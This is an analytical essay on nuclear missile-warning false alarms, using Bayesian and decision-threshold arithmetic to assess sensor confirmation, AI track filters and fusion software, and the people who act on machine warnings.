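Suppose the sensor gives one false alarm every ten years, so f is 1 in 3,650, and the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million in peacetime, or about one attack in 27,000 years, and 1 in 1,000 in a severe crisis. If a second sensor also gives a false alarm in one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, f/100 replaces f in the formula. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance of an attack.

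| Evidence | Chance that it is real, peacetime | Chance that it is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.04% | 78% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| The second sensor agrees, but shares a tenth of the first one's errors | 0.3% | 97% |
| The second sensor agrees, but shares all of the first one's errors | 0.04% | 78% |

The sensor is equally accurate in both columns. The same alarm is almost certainly false in peacetime but probably real in the crisis, because the leader already had more reason to expect an attack. Even if two independent sensors both report an attack in peacetime, the alarm is still about 96 percent likely to be false.

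The last row shows why confirmation requires different kinds of sensor. If whatever causes a false alarm in the first sensor always causes one in the second, the second will report an attack whether or not one is coming, so its report adds no evidence. The November 1979 alarm came close to this. Test data on NORAD's display could imitate a satellite report and a radar report together, and officers caught the error only because some data reached them by a separate path. Two-sensor confirmation therefore needs independent computers and communication lines as well as independent sensors. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

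A second sensor can be as informative when it reports nothing as when it confirms an attack. If it would detect 99 percent of real attacks but reports nothing, the 78 percent probability of a real attack in the crisis column falls to under 4 percent. Something like this happened on October 3, 1979, when a radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer held off calling senior officials because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. But the lack of a second report is evidence against an attack only if the second sensor could have detected the attack by then. Petrov's radars could not have, and neither could the Greenland radar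 in the first 17 minutes of a glide vehicle's flight to Minot.

Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger. Officers who had just spent several minutes dismissing nonsense on their screens might also dismiss a real attack that followed. An attacker able to plant false data could exploit this.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, reported seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD had expressed no confidence in any of them. At that rate, a one-sensor alarm in the illustrative crisis would be about 48 percent likely to be real. Officers examined 78 possible threats in 1979 alone, and at that rate the probability would be under half a percent. An analyst should use the false alarm rate for the kind of warning that would reach the leader.

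Nobody knows that rate for a new system. The Soviet satellites joined the warning network in 1983, the same year they misread the clouds. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 Russia had over 15 years of data on natural events that can fool a sensor. China is now building both the sensors and the option to act on their warnings. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security warned in the notice for a 2026 seminar that this could raise both the chance and the consequences of technical errors.

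American procedure has at times given a crisis more weight than Bayes' rule justifies. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who studied nuclear command, found that NORAD in effect treated satellites, radars and strategic intelligence as three equal sources, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. In the example, an alarm with a 78 percent chance of being real would get the label meant for one with a 99.7 percent chance.

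### How likely is likely enough

Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. If the government launches on a false alarm, it starts a nuclear war, with harm C. If it waits and the attack is real, it suffers an extra loss V, which is whatever launching would have saved. V excludes the damage that the incoming warheads will do whether or not the government launches.

Expected cost of launching = (1 − p)C

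Expected cost of waiting = pV

Launching has the lower expected cost when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + V)

The right-hand side is the launch threshold. If waiting during a real attack would add almost no harm, V is near zero and the threshold is near 1, so the government should launch only if it is practically certain that the attack is real. If waiting would be as bad as starting a war by mistake, V equals C and the threshold is one half.

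| V as a share of C | Launch threshold | One-sensor alarm in the crisis (78%) | Two-sensor alarm in the crisis (99.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | Wait | Wait |
| 1/100 | 99% | Wait | Launch |
| 1/10 | 91% | Wait | Launch |
| 1/2 | 67% | Launch | Launch |
| 1 | 50% | Launch | Launch |

A weaker second-strike capability raises V, because fewer weapons would survive an attack. If a country's V rises from a tenth of C to half of C, a one-sensor alarm that it would have waited out would justify a launch, even though the sensor, the alarm and the opponent are the same. Making V five times larger changes the decision as much as making the evidence for an attack five times stronger. The margin is much wider in peacetime, when even the two-sensor alarm, with a 3.5 percent probability of a real attack, would justify a launch only if waiting were 27 times as bad as an accidental nuclear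 war.

The formula also explains why officers in 1979 and 1980 started engines on such poor evidence. Starting a bomber's engines by mistake does little harm, while leaving it on the runway during an attack could mean losing it. If the mistake is a thousandth as bad as the loss, the threshold is 0.1 percent. A mistaken start still carries some risk, because the other side may notice. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as a threat and start a chain reaction, a US defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

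### Where the formula can mislead

A leader may refuse to launch however strong the evidence is. For that leader, the threshold is above 1 and the formula cannot be used to predict the decision. This possibility lowers the overall risk but does not remove it, because other leaders may be willing to launch and an opponent cannot know in advance whether the one in office would.

A more serious objection is that launching may save very little. It cannot stop the warheads already in flight, and many of the silos it would hit would already be empty. It might destroy weapons that the attacker held back, but it would also kill enormous numbers of people and could provoke further strikes. If V counts only the lives of a country's own citizens, it could be close to zero even when the country is about to lose its whole force, and the threshold would stay near 1. On this view, a weak second strike should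 not make a careful leader any quicker to launch.

The objection is right about the moment of decision, but governments choose launch postures long before then. They threaten retaliation to prevent an attack, and a threat that nobody would carry out may not deter. A government can therefore have good reason to prepare sensors, plans and crews for a prompt launch, even if retaliating would save nobody. When an alarm comes, the leader is then following a procedure designed for launching. A vulnerable force lowers the certainty required for launch to the extent that leaders value retaliation for its own sake or follow plans that assume they do.

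The leader also has to estimate V, the harm from waiting, and can get it wrong. Suppose V is really a twentieth of C, which puts the threshold at 95 percent. If pessimistic planners have persuaded the leader that V is half of C, the leader will launch at 67 percent, and the one-sensor crisis alarm is enough. The leader can misjudge C too, because someone who already thinks that war is unavoidable will see less harm in starting it by mistake.

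A crisis can change both sides of the comparison. It raises p, as the Bayes table shows. It may also raise V if the leader fears losing command centers or satellites, or lower V if submarines leave port and mobile launchers leave their garrisons. But the opponent may see these movements as preparation for an attack and raise its own estimate of p.

### An estimate of the yearly risk

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the probability that the United States or Russia launches because of a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. A false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the president for a decision, and the president has to launch. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results, separately for calm periods and crises.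 It treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate.

During calm periods, only an alarm that two sensors seem to confirm can reach the leader. In a crisis, an alarm from one sensor can also reach the leader if officers don't resolve it within the decision time. In the model, the chance of this is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If the average is two minutes (assumed here for illustration), one alarm in 1,100 is still unresolved after a decision time of 14 minutes, compared with 37 in 100 after a decision time of two minutes.

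The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, when each year had 43 to 255 display conferences and zero or two threat assessment conferences. The yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis ranges from 0 to 6 percent, though 2 percent is most likely, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Terrorists who set off a nuclear weapon could also cause a false alarm, but this adds little to the risk.

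| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly probability | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first column, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how likely a leader is to launch after a serious false alarm, because there is little historical evidence. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one such alarm, the Norwegian rocket. For events that have never happened, they use a formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After one alarm without a launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases to count, and the formula gives one half.

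The crisis figures also look high. The model's average yearly chance of a crisis is about 2.7 percent, so a 1 percent yearly risk of mistaken launch from crises implies that each crisis has roughly a 37 percent chance of ending in one, or about 20 to 55 percent if the 1 percent is rounded. With the illustrative sensor used earlier, which produces one false alarm per decade in each country, the chance of even one alarm during a three-week crisis is only about 1.2 percent. The fault tree's estimate is much higher because it counts everyday alarms, about eight in each country during an average crisis, and allows any that remain unresolved to become grounds for launch.

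The model also assumes that Russia's procedures work like America's. If Russia would wait for explosions on its territory before launching, most of the Russian share of the risk disappears. But Barrett and colleagues warn that the model may underestimate the total risk because it leaves out many possible failures.

The historical record is too short to establish the yearly risk of inadvertent nuclear war precisely. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, rule out a constant yearly risk above 8 percent with 95 percent confidence. Extending the record to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6 percent. If the risk had been 2 percent every year since 1975, the chance of reaching 2026 without an inadvertent war would have been 36 percent.

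The model is more useful for comparing changes than for predicting the yearly risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that any submarine missile took as long to arrive as one fired from land, the median estimate of that risk would fall from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent. The sensors would give as many false alarms, but officers would have time to recognize more of them as false.

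## How to assess AI in a missile warning system

The main argument for using AI in missile warning is that it could help officers check each alarm faster and so recognize more false alarms in time.

### What is in use and what is only planned

The best-documented project is a filter to remove false missile tracks. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into the path of one object. According to the original Space Force notice, Sodders's *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (2023), personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A potential event therefore appears about every seven minutes, but only five or six a month are real. Anita McCorvey, whose team maintains the warning satellite systems, proposed using machine learning to remove most of the false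 tracks, and won $3 million for the idea in an internal competition. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding a real one.

In January 2024, the military technology news site C4ISRNET reported that Northrop Grumman, the defense company developing the software, planned to deliver it in early 2025. It is unclear whether the company did so. In March 2025, its web page *Ground Systems* still called the software a "concept" and gave the reduction as 70 percent. Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have announced since then that the software is in service.

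The American missile warning system probably uses machine learning. On September 23, 2025, the Space Force accepted FORGE, new software for processing infrared satellite data, at a base in Colorado. SciTec (2025), the company that developed it, says FORGE uses machine learning "throughout the stack" and can detect more threats, and stealthier ones, sooner. Space Systems Command, which bought the software, and Space Operations Command, which uses it, said it improved accuracy and speed but did not mention AI. So the claim that AI is a large part of FORGE comes from the company that sells it.

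The most ambitious American plan was still a request for proposals in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats (Military Times, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). Its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, along with confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. An analyst might check each alert, a person might supervise the software and step in when necessary, or the alert might feed an "automated" workflow. The notice does not mention nuclear weapons. Companies had until September 24 to respond, so a working system is some way off.

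The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing to automate nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the same satellites serve nuclear and conventional warning, so software that the Pentagon buys for conventional war could also process the data behind a nuclear alarm.

### From a heat signal to a confidence score

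An infrared satellite repeatedly scans the Earth, and software records a detection wherever a point is much brighter than expected from its surroundings. The software then predicts where a moving object would be in the next scan and searches a small area around that spot, called a prediction gate. If detections keep appearing inside the gate, the software joins them into a track.

A single satellite measures direction and brightness but not distance. To estimate speed and altitude, the software needs a second satellite's view or has to assume the object started from the ground. It can then calculate the features that separate missiles from clutter. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge of the filter, named speed, shape and altitude, and the Space Force notice mentions dozens of features. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests also comparing the infrared signature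 with those of known missiles.

A classifier is a program that turns such features into a score. It learns each feature's weight from past tracks that people have labeled real or false. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each feature adds or subtracts points, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts the total s into a confidence. The points in this example are invented.

| Feature | Missile | Sunlit cloud |
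|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −7 | −7 |
| Sudden bright heat | +3 | +3 |
| Speed | +4 (accelerating) | −1 (almost still) |
| Altitude | +3 (climbing) | −1 (constant) |
| Shape | +1 (a point) | −1 (a patch) |
| Total | 4 | −7 |
| Confidence that it is a missile | 98% | 0.1% |

The starting value of −7 corresponds to about one real missile in every 1,100 tracks. The cloud is as bright as the missile, but its other features cancel that out. Northrop's filter may well use a more complicated method, which would make it harder for an operator to see why a track got its score.

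The 98 percent is the software's confidence that the object is a missile. It is not the probability of a nuclear attack, because a test launch, a satellite launch or a conventional missile could produce a very similar track.

### Where to set the alarm cutoff

The software raises an alarm when the score passes a cutoff. A higher cutoff causes fewer false alarms but misses more missiles. Suppose the software examines 6,500 false tracks a month, and the scores of false tracks and real missiles follow bell curves of the same width, with averages five standard deviations apart. The cutoff in this table is in standard deviations above the average score of false tracks.

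| Cutoff | False tracks that pass | Real missiles missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,000 a month | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | About 150 a month | 1 in 740 |
| 3 | About 9 a month | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | One every five months | 1 in 6 |

The first cutoff removes 84 percent of false tracks, close to the result of the Space Force trial, and almost never misses a missile. But it would be useless as an alarm for a president. To let through only one false track in ten years, this classifier would need a cutoff so high that it missed 38 percent of missiles. A better classifier, with averages further apart, would improve both columns, but moving the cutoff improves one column only by making the other worse.

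As with the launch threshold, the right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false track on an operator's screen wastes a minute, while a missed missile could be a disaster, so the cutoff for showing a track should be low. An alert to the president needs much stronger evidence, so a score just high enough to put a track on the screen should never be enough by itself to wake the president.

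Second-strike capability also affects where a country sets the cutoff for alerting its leaders. A country with a secure second strike can set a high cutoff, while one that expects to lose its missiles has more reason to fear missing a real attack and will want a low one. Vulnerability can therefore lead to more false alarms reaching leaders, as well as lowering the launch threshold.

An analyst should also ask what happens to tracks below the cutoff. The Space Force notice describes a drop in "false events presented to operators", which suggests that the software would hide some tracks. But Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. Hiding tracks saves more time, but if the software hides a real missile, the operator can't correct the mistake.

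FORGE may offset some of the Northrop filter's reduction in false tracks. FORGE makes the system more sensitive, and Stengel says that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If greater sensitivity raised the number of false tracks fivefold, an 80 percent cut would only return it to its original level.

### How the software can fail, and how a test would show it

The Space Force trial missed no missiles, but the notice does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real missiles. If the usual ratio held, there were about 83. A filter that misses 3.5 percent of missiles would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all 83. If half the tracks were real, a filter that misses about 1 in 17,000 would have the same chance of catching them all. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 real missiles and no misses. Recording that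 many would take over 40 years at five or six a month. A war can supply them much faster, but hundreds of launches of the same few types are less informative than the same number of varied launches.

None of these launches was part of a large nuclear attack, because there has never been one. Horowitz points out that developers would therefore have to train an attack-warning algorithm on simulated data, which increases the risk of a flaw. For example, if simulated plumes are smoother than real ones, the algorithm might learn to look for smooth plumes. A tester can check for this by training a second classifier to tell simulated launches from recorded ones. If the classifier can do this easily, the simulation differs from reality in ways that the warning software may also have learned. Testers should also hold back all the data from one war or one country, instead of a random sample of tracks.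 Two satellites often detect the same launch, and a random sample could put one view in the training data and the other in the test.

Glide vehicles make the shortage of data worse. Their launches resemble those of other rockets, but few recordings exist of the long glide that follows, and a classifier trained only on ballistic missiles might classify the glide as clutter. Stengel says developers have to add each new weapon to the training data. Until they have data on a new weapon, a tester could remove a familiar missile from the training data and measure how often the software still recognizes it. If the detection rate fell from 99.9 percent to 80 percent, nobody should rely on that software to recognize an unfamiliar glider.

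The Pentagon may struggle to run such tests. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation lists the need for realistic copies of new threats, and for simulations with well-understood limits, among the top five challenges for American missile defense. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the same office lacks the right facilities, tools and expertise to test major weapons against AI and hypersonics.

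Confidence scores can mislead even when the classifier ranks tracks in the right order. In a well-calibrated system, about 90 of every 100 tracks with a score of 90 percent turn out to be real. Developers often train on equal numbers of real and false examples, because a classifier learns little from data in which almost everything is false. The resulting scores are too high when real tracks are rare. A score of 97 percent, for example, means odds of about 32 to 1 that a track is real. If false tracks outnumber real ones 1,200 to 1, the correct odds are 32 to 1,200, a chance of less than 3 percent. Developers can correct for this if they know the true ratio, but the ratio changes when a war begins. Testers can check calibration by grouping past tracks by score and counting how many in each group were real, separately for quiet months and for wars. This works less well at the top of the scale,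 because even 1,000 tracks with a score of 99.9 percent should include only about one false track, which makes 99.9 hard to distinguish from 99.8.

An opponent can also try to fool the software. Horowitz mentions hacking and "spoofing" (feeding the software false signals) by an adversary or a third party. A third country might want two rivals to fight, or an attacker might want its missiles to look like clutter. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Swedish arms and conflict research institute SIPRI, warns that machine-learning systems are particularly susceptible to attacks that cause critical errors in threat assessment. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal this weakness, because an attacker picks cases that are missing from the test data. The developer needs a separate team that knows how the software works and searches for the smallest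 change in heat or motion that reverses its answer. The team should then check whether a real rocket or decoy could produce that change.

Fusion software, which combines data from several sensors, can make one sensor's error look like agreement between sensors. Suppose a satellite reports a missile and the software points a radar at the area. To avoid missing a faint object, the software lowers the radar's detection cutoff there, which raises the chance that noise will register as a missile from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The radar's agreement is now about 50 times weaker as evidence, but the screen may still show two sensors confirming an attack. A tester can find this fault by inserting a false track into the satellite data without changing the radar data. If the combined score rises enough to trigger an alarm, the radar isn't providing an independent check.

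Including intelligence reports, as the Defense Innovation Unit intends, could also lead leaders to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the reports point to a crisis, and the software has already taken this into account when it gives an alarm a 78 percent chance of being real. A leader who doesn't know this might adjust for the crisis again. If the leader multiplies the odds by ten, the estimate rises to 97 percent. The unit's demand for a record of where data came from would help only if officers could see each sensor's separate report within a few minutes.

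Testers should compare the software with trained operators as well as with older software. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, reports that one Space Force specialist was faster and more accurate than automation at a missile-reporting task every time. One talented operator is not a representative sample, but a vendor's comparison with an older program would not have revealed that difference.

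### Chinese writing on false alarms and fusion

China is a useful test of whether a country with a vulnerable force worries more about missed attacks. In 2018 Lora Saalman, a specialist on China's military, wrote *Fear of False Negatives* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that her analysis covered 904 technical Chinese-language writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese authors focused mainly on solving false negatives, which in a warning system are missed attacks.

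That fits the prediction, but the review is eight years old and describes what technical authors chose to study, which may differ from what commanders want. Chinese researchers have since published several studies of false alarms. Richter and Tom cite studies by researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites (2019) and how to suppress them (2020). A 2021 paper proposed combining several scans inside a prediction gate to reduce false alarms. The same year, an expert cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 in the military newspaper PLA Daily to argue against automated retaliation.

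Richter and Tom are more concerned about sensor fusion, which merges data from many sensors. Researchers associated with the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang have tried to use it to speed up missile recognition, and other military researchers have used AI models to combine several sensors' measurements into a single output. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. But Richter and Tom argue that officers under pressure might accept one high-confidence answer instead of checking whether two different kinds of sensor agree.

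They conclude that China "likely lacks" two-sensor confirmation, although it has built the satellites and radars it would need. They think China prefers technical solutions because political or procedural safeguards would slow its response. Their evidence includes official praise for a Rocket Force research director who eliminated security measures that had slowed command and control.

"Likely" seems too strong for this evidence. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders can't judge the matter with high confidence, and that fusion doesn't rule out a two-sensor rule. The United States has such a rule, and its Defense Innovation Unit wants fused data too. China would probably keep its launch procedures secret, so technical journals might not mention a two-sensor rule even if China had one. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* also describes a continuing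 debate among Chinese experts about AI's weaknesses in processing warning data, so not all of them share the optimists' view.

Richter and Tom name three signs that would point to a two-sensor rule:

- Officers use the fused result only as advice, and check it against other sensors before they report to leaders.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each kind of sensor.
- Chinese leaders or political writers discuss the danger of false alarms more often.

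They found few of these signs in Chinese military writing. The second sign would be the strongest evidence, because it would show that engineers designed the system to keep the two judgments apart. How much the answer matters depends on whether China would launch on a warning.

### Predicting a launch before it happens

Some software tries to predict a launch from preparations such as unusual activity at a missile base. A second sensor can check a reported launch by looking for heat and motion, but it can't check a prediction this way because no missile is in the air. The software has to infer what a government intends, and the same preparations could be for an exercise, a bluff or a defensive alert.

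Even a very accurate predictor would mostly give false warnings. Suppose a country holds 100 large exercises a year and launches a nuclear attack once in 1,000 years. If the predictor recognizes 99 percent of real attacks and mistakes 1 percent of exercises for attacks, it will give about one false warning a year and one correct warning in 1,000 years.

In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warned that such predictions could lead to preemptive strikes. The article connects AI with "left of launch" operations, which stop an opponent's missiles before they fly, and traces the term to a 2014 memo from the heads of the US Army and Navy. The passage it quotes groups left-of-launch methods with "other non-kinetic means of defense", which would describe hacking and jamming but not bombing. The passage does not mention AI. A later Trump administration review of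 missile defense added attack operations, which the physicist Laura Grego called "a kinetic version of left of launch". These documents support the claim that American missile defense policy came to include strikes before launch, but not the claim that AI predictions would trigger them.

The New Republic article's main example of AI is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform to help with strategic decisions. The article reports that the company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000, or 78 percent, right. That overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the software would warn of a nuclear attack. Somebody who had predicted every morning since 1946 that no country would launch a nuclear attack that day would always have been right, without being able to foresee an attack. An analyst would need to know how many predictions were about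 launches, how often the software predicted a launch that didn't happen, and how many launches it missed.

Prediction could also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had identified activity at Pakistani bases that India could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is the company's own account, but the use makes sense because an explanation for suspicious activity gives a government a reason to wait.

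The danger is greatest when a government fears that its own missiles could be destroyed. SIPRI notes that a state which believes a nuclear attack is imminent may see a preemptive strike as its best option. Such a strike could follow from a forecast alone, without the sensor report that a launch on a false warning requires. If the government instead put its forces on alert, the opponent's software might classify that as preparation for an attack. The Defense Innovation Unit also asks for "predictive threat behaviors" in its notice. The phrase could mean a maneuvering missile's next turn or an opponent's next decision, and the Pentagon should keep the two kinds of prediction separate. Officers should use a forecast of an opponent's intentions to decide where to look, and never count it as one of the two sensors.

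### How much AI could help

Many analysts expect AI to reduce the danger of false alarms if governments use it carefully. Scharre and Depp argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning. Horowitz adds that recognizing a launch faster could give decision-makers more time to deliberate.

How much time AI saves depends on what causes the delay. In the Minot example, no software can make the Greenland radar detect a warhead before it rises above the horizon. But if officers need four minutes to judge and report the radar data, software that halved that time would give the president 12 minutes for an ordinary warhead instead of 10. AI could help more with glide vehicles by finding them among the clutter in satellite images, which could recover about seven minutes once enough suitable satellites are in orbit.

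Faster checking of alarms could be more valuable than faster detection. If the decision time is two minutes and alarms take an average of two minutes to resolve, Barrett and colleagues' formula predicts that 37 of every 100 alarms will still be unresolved when the time runs out. If AI cut the average to one minute, 14 would be unresolved. This assumes that AI speeds up the checking of difficult alarms as much as easy ones, which is doubtful because difficult alarms often resemble nothing in its training data.

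A filter for false tracks would not have helped with every past false alarm. It might have caught the 1983 error, when sunlit clouds looked like missiles, but the Soviet satellites were new and had few past errors for it to learn from. It would probably have accepted the simulated attack in 1979, because the simulation imitated real missiles. In 1980 the faulty chip was in the communications equipment, so a filter on satellite data would not have helped. The Norwegian rocket was real, and the radar crews needed the launch notice more than a better classifier.

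Agahi suggests using AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. Even a simple program could have flagged the nonsensical missile counts of 1980, or the mismatch between NORAD's display and the sensors in 1979. Using AI this way is also safer, because it can give officers a reason to doubt an alarm but doesn't add a new reason to believe one. The software still needs testing against real launches, since an oversensitive fault detector could mistake an actual attack for a fault.

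The case for AI therefore holds under fairly specific conditions. The filter has to pass tests on missiles absent from its training, and operators must be able to see what it rejected. Each kind of sensor needs its own assessment, so that officers can still tell whether two kinds independently agree. The government also has to use the gains to act more cautiously. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind could push a state toward more automation or a launch-on-warning posture. A state worried about its second strike might use better software to justify a faster launch procedure, and its leader would then have no more time than before. Horowitz raises a similar concern that a military that trusts the software completely may cut the number of watch officers, leaving fewer people who could recognize the next false alarm.

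## How to assess the people who act on machine warnings

A military that keeps its watch officers must also make sure they can correct the software. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion can either approve it or guess that it's wrong. To do better, officers need time to question the alarm, information that doesn't come from the software, the authority to reject the warning, and no penalty for rejecting it. It isn't clear that anyone in the American chain of command has all four.

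| Person | Time | Information besides the alarm | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | A few minutes | Data directly from several sensors | Can report low confidence, but can't stop the president |
| President | Under ten minutes | Mostly what officers report | Complete |
| Launch crew | Enough to check the order's codes | None about the warning | Can refuse, but two other crews can launch the same missiles |

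Because the president has the power to act but the duty officer has the best information, the officer's doubts must reach the president in time. A summary screen that shows only a combined score could leave out those doubts.

Penalties matter because one of the two mistakes an officer can make is much worse than the other. Suppose an officer thinks that dismissing a real attack would be 100 times as bad as passing on a false alarm. By the same arithmetic as for the launch threshold, the officer should pass on any alarm with more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. This is sensible for the first person in the chain, but if everyone above reasons the same way, an alarm can reach the president even though nobody who passed it on believed it.

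Punishing officers who dismiss alarms would make this worse. Little is public about how militaries treat such officers, although Petrov, who dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983, said he was later reprimanded for not filling in the log. Software might add to the pressure to accept alarms, because an officer who overrules a score of 97 percent leaves a record of doing so, while one who follows it can blame the software.

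Trainers can learn almost nothing about whether officers are checking the software from how often they agree with it. If the software is wrong about 10 events in every 10,000, an officer who approves everything agrees with it 100 percent of the time, and one who catches every error agrees 99.9 percent of the time. To tell them apart, trainers have to insert false alarms into exercises. If officers reject 59 out of 59, the trainers can be 95 percent confident that officers would accept fewer than 5 percent of similar false alarms. The exercises also need realistic simulated attacks, because an officer who rejects everything would pass a test that contained only false alarms.

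### The Nuclear Biscuit experiment

As far as is known, no American president has had to decide whether to launch during an alarm, so researchers study volunteers instead. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the president's code card. They tested it on Princeton students and Washington policy professionals from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

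The participant plays the president, whose advisers report that 299 missiles are heading for the United States and offer three retaliatory strikes. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* gives a time limit of 15 minutes and a death toll from the strikes of between 5 and 45 million people. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the time to decide at seven minutes, perhaps because the briefing takes up the rest. In a Guardian reporter's account in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, advisers also suggested delegating launch authority to the vice president in case the president died. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, and participants never learn what happens next.

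Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. Kütt told the Guardian that most people so far had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". According to Riles, two-thirds launched, even when advisers warned them that the alarm might be false. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes one experiment and two further controlled observations, so the figures may cover different groups. It is therefore safer to say that a majority launched than to give an exact rate.

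Weiner told the Guardian that participants felt they were deciding under uncertainty. In the interview with Riles, Weiner said that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and try to protect military assets more than human lives. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, so readers can compare that interpretation with what participants said.

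Weiner concludes that a president facing an incoming attack may not meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making. But a decision to launch does not by itself show that the president failed to meet them, because someone who calmly weighed the options would also launch if they were almost certain the attack was real and thought waiting would do great harm.

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes better evidence from a separate survey experiment that Weiner ran. More people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Participants could refuse even when the option was not listed, so listing it should not have affected anyone weighing costs and benefits.

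The list of options can also push people toward a strike. In a survey about a war with Iran, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues offered a choice between no strike, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and a strike that would kill two million. Many people who had refused to strike when given only two choices picked the smaller strike, which looked better beside the larger one. Whoever drafts the president's book of strike options, whether an officer or a program, therefore has some influence over the launch threshold without recommending any option.

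The Nuclear Biscuit also offers evidence on whether a secure second strike makes leaders more patient. Its simulation includes the real American force, submarines and all, yet most participants launched before the silo missiles were lost. If presidents behave the same way, secure submarines give less protection against a false alarm than the theory predicts. But the experiment did not vary how safe the submarines were. Researchers could test the theory directly by telling half the participants that the submarines were safe and the other half that an enemy had found them, then comparing how many in each group launched.

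The volunteers also knew that nobody would die. A real president might be more frightened, more cautious or better prepared, and the experiment can't show which.

### Does experience with AI make people more careful?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Nuclear Biscuit experiment does not measure it, because the participants heard from human advisers. Horowitz describes older research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that does. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

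The second error is more worrying for missile warning. Two-sensor confirmation gives officers a separate source of evidence, but these participants had reliable separate evidence and still followed the machine. In a similar wartime case in 2003, the American Patriot air defense system shot at friendly aircraft, which Horowitz attributes partly to false confidence in how the system distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft.

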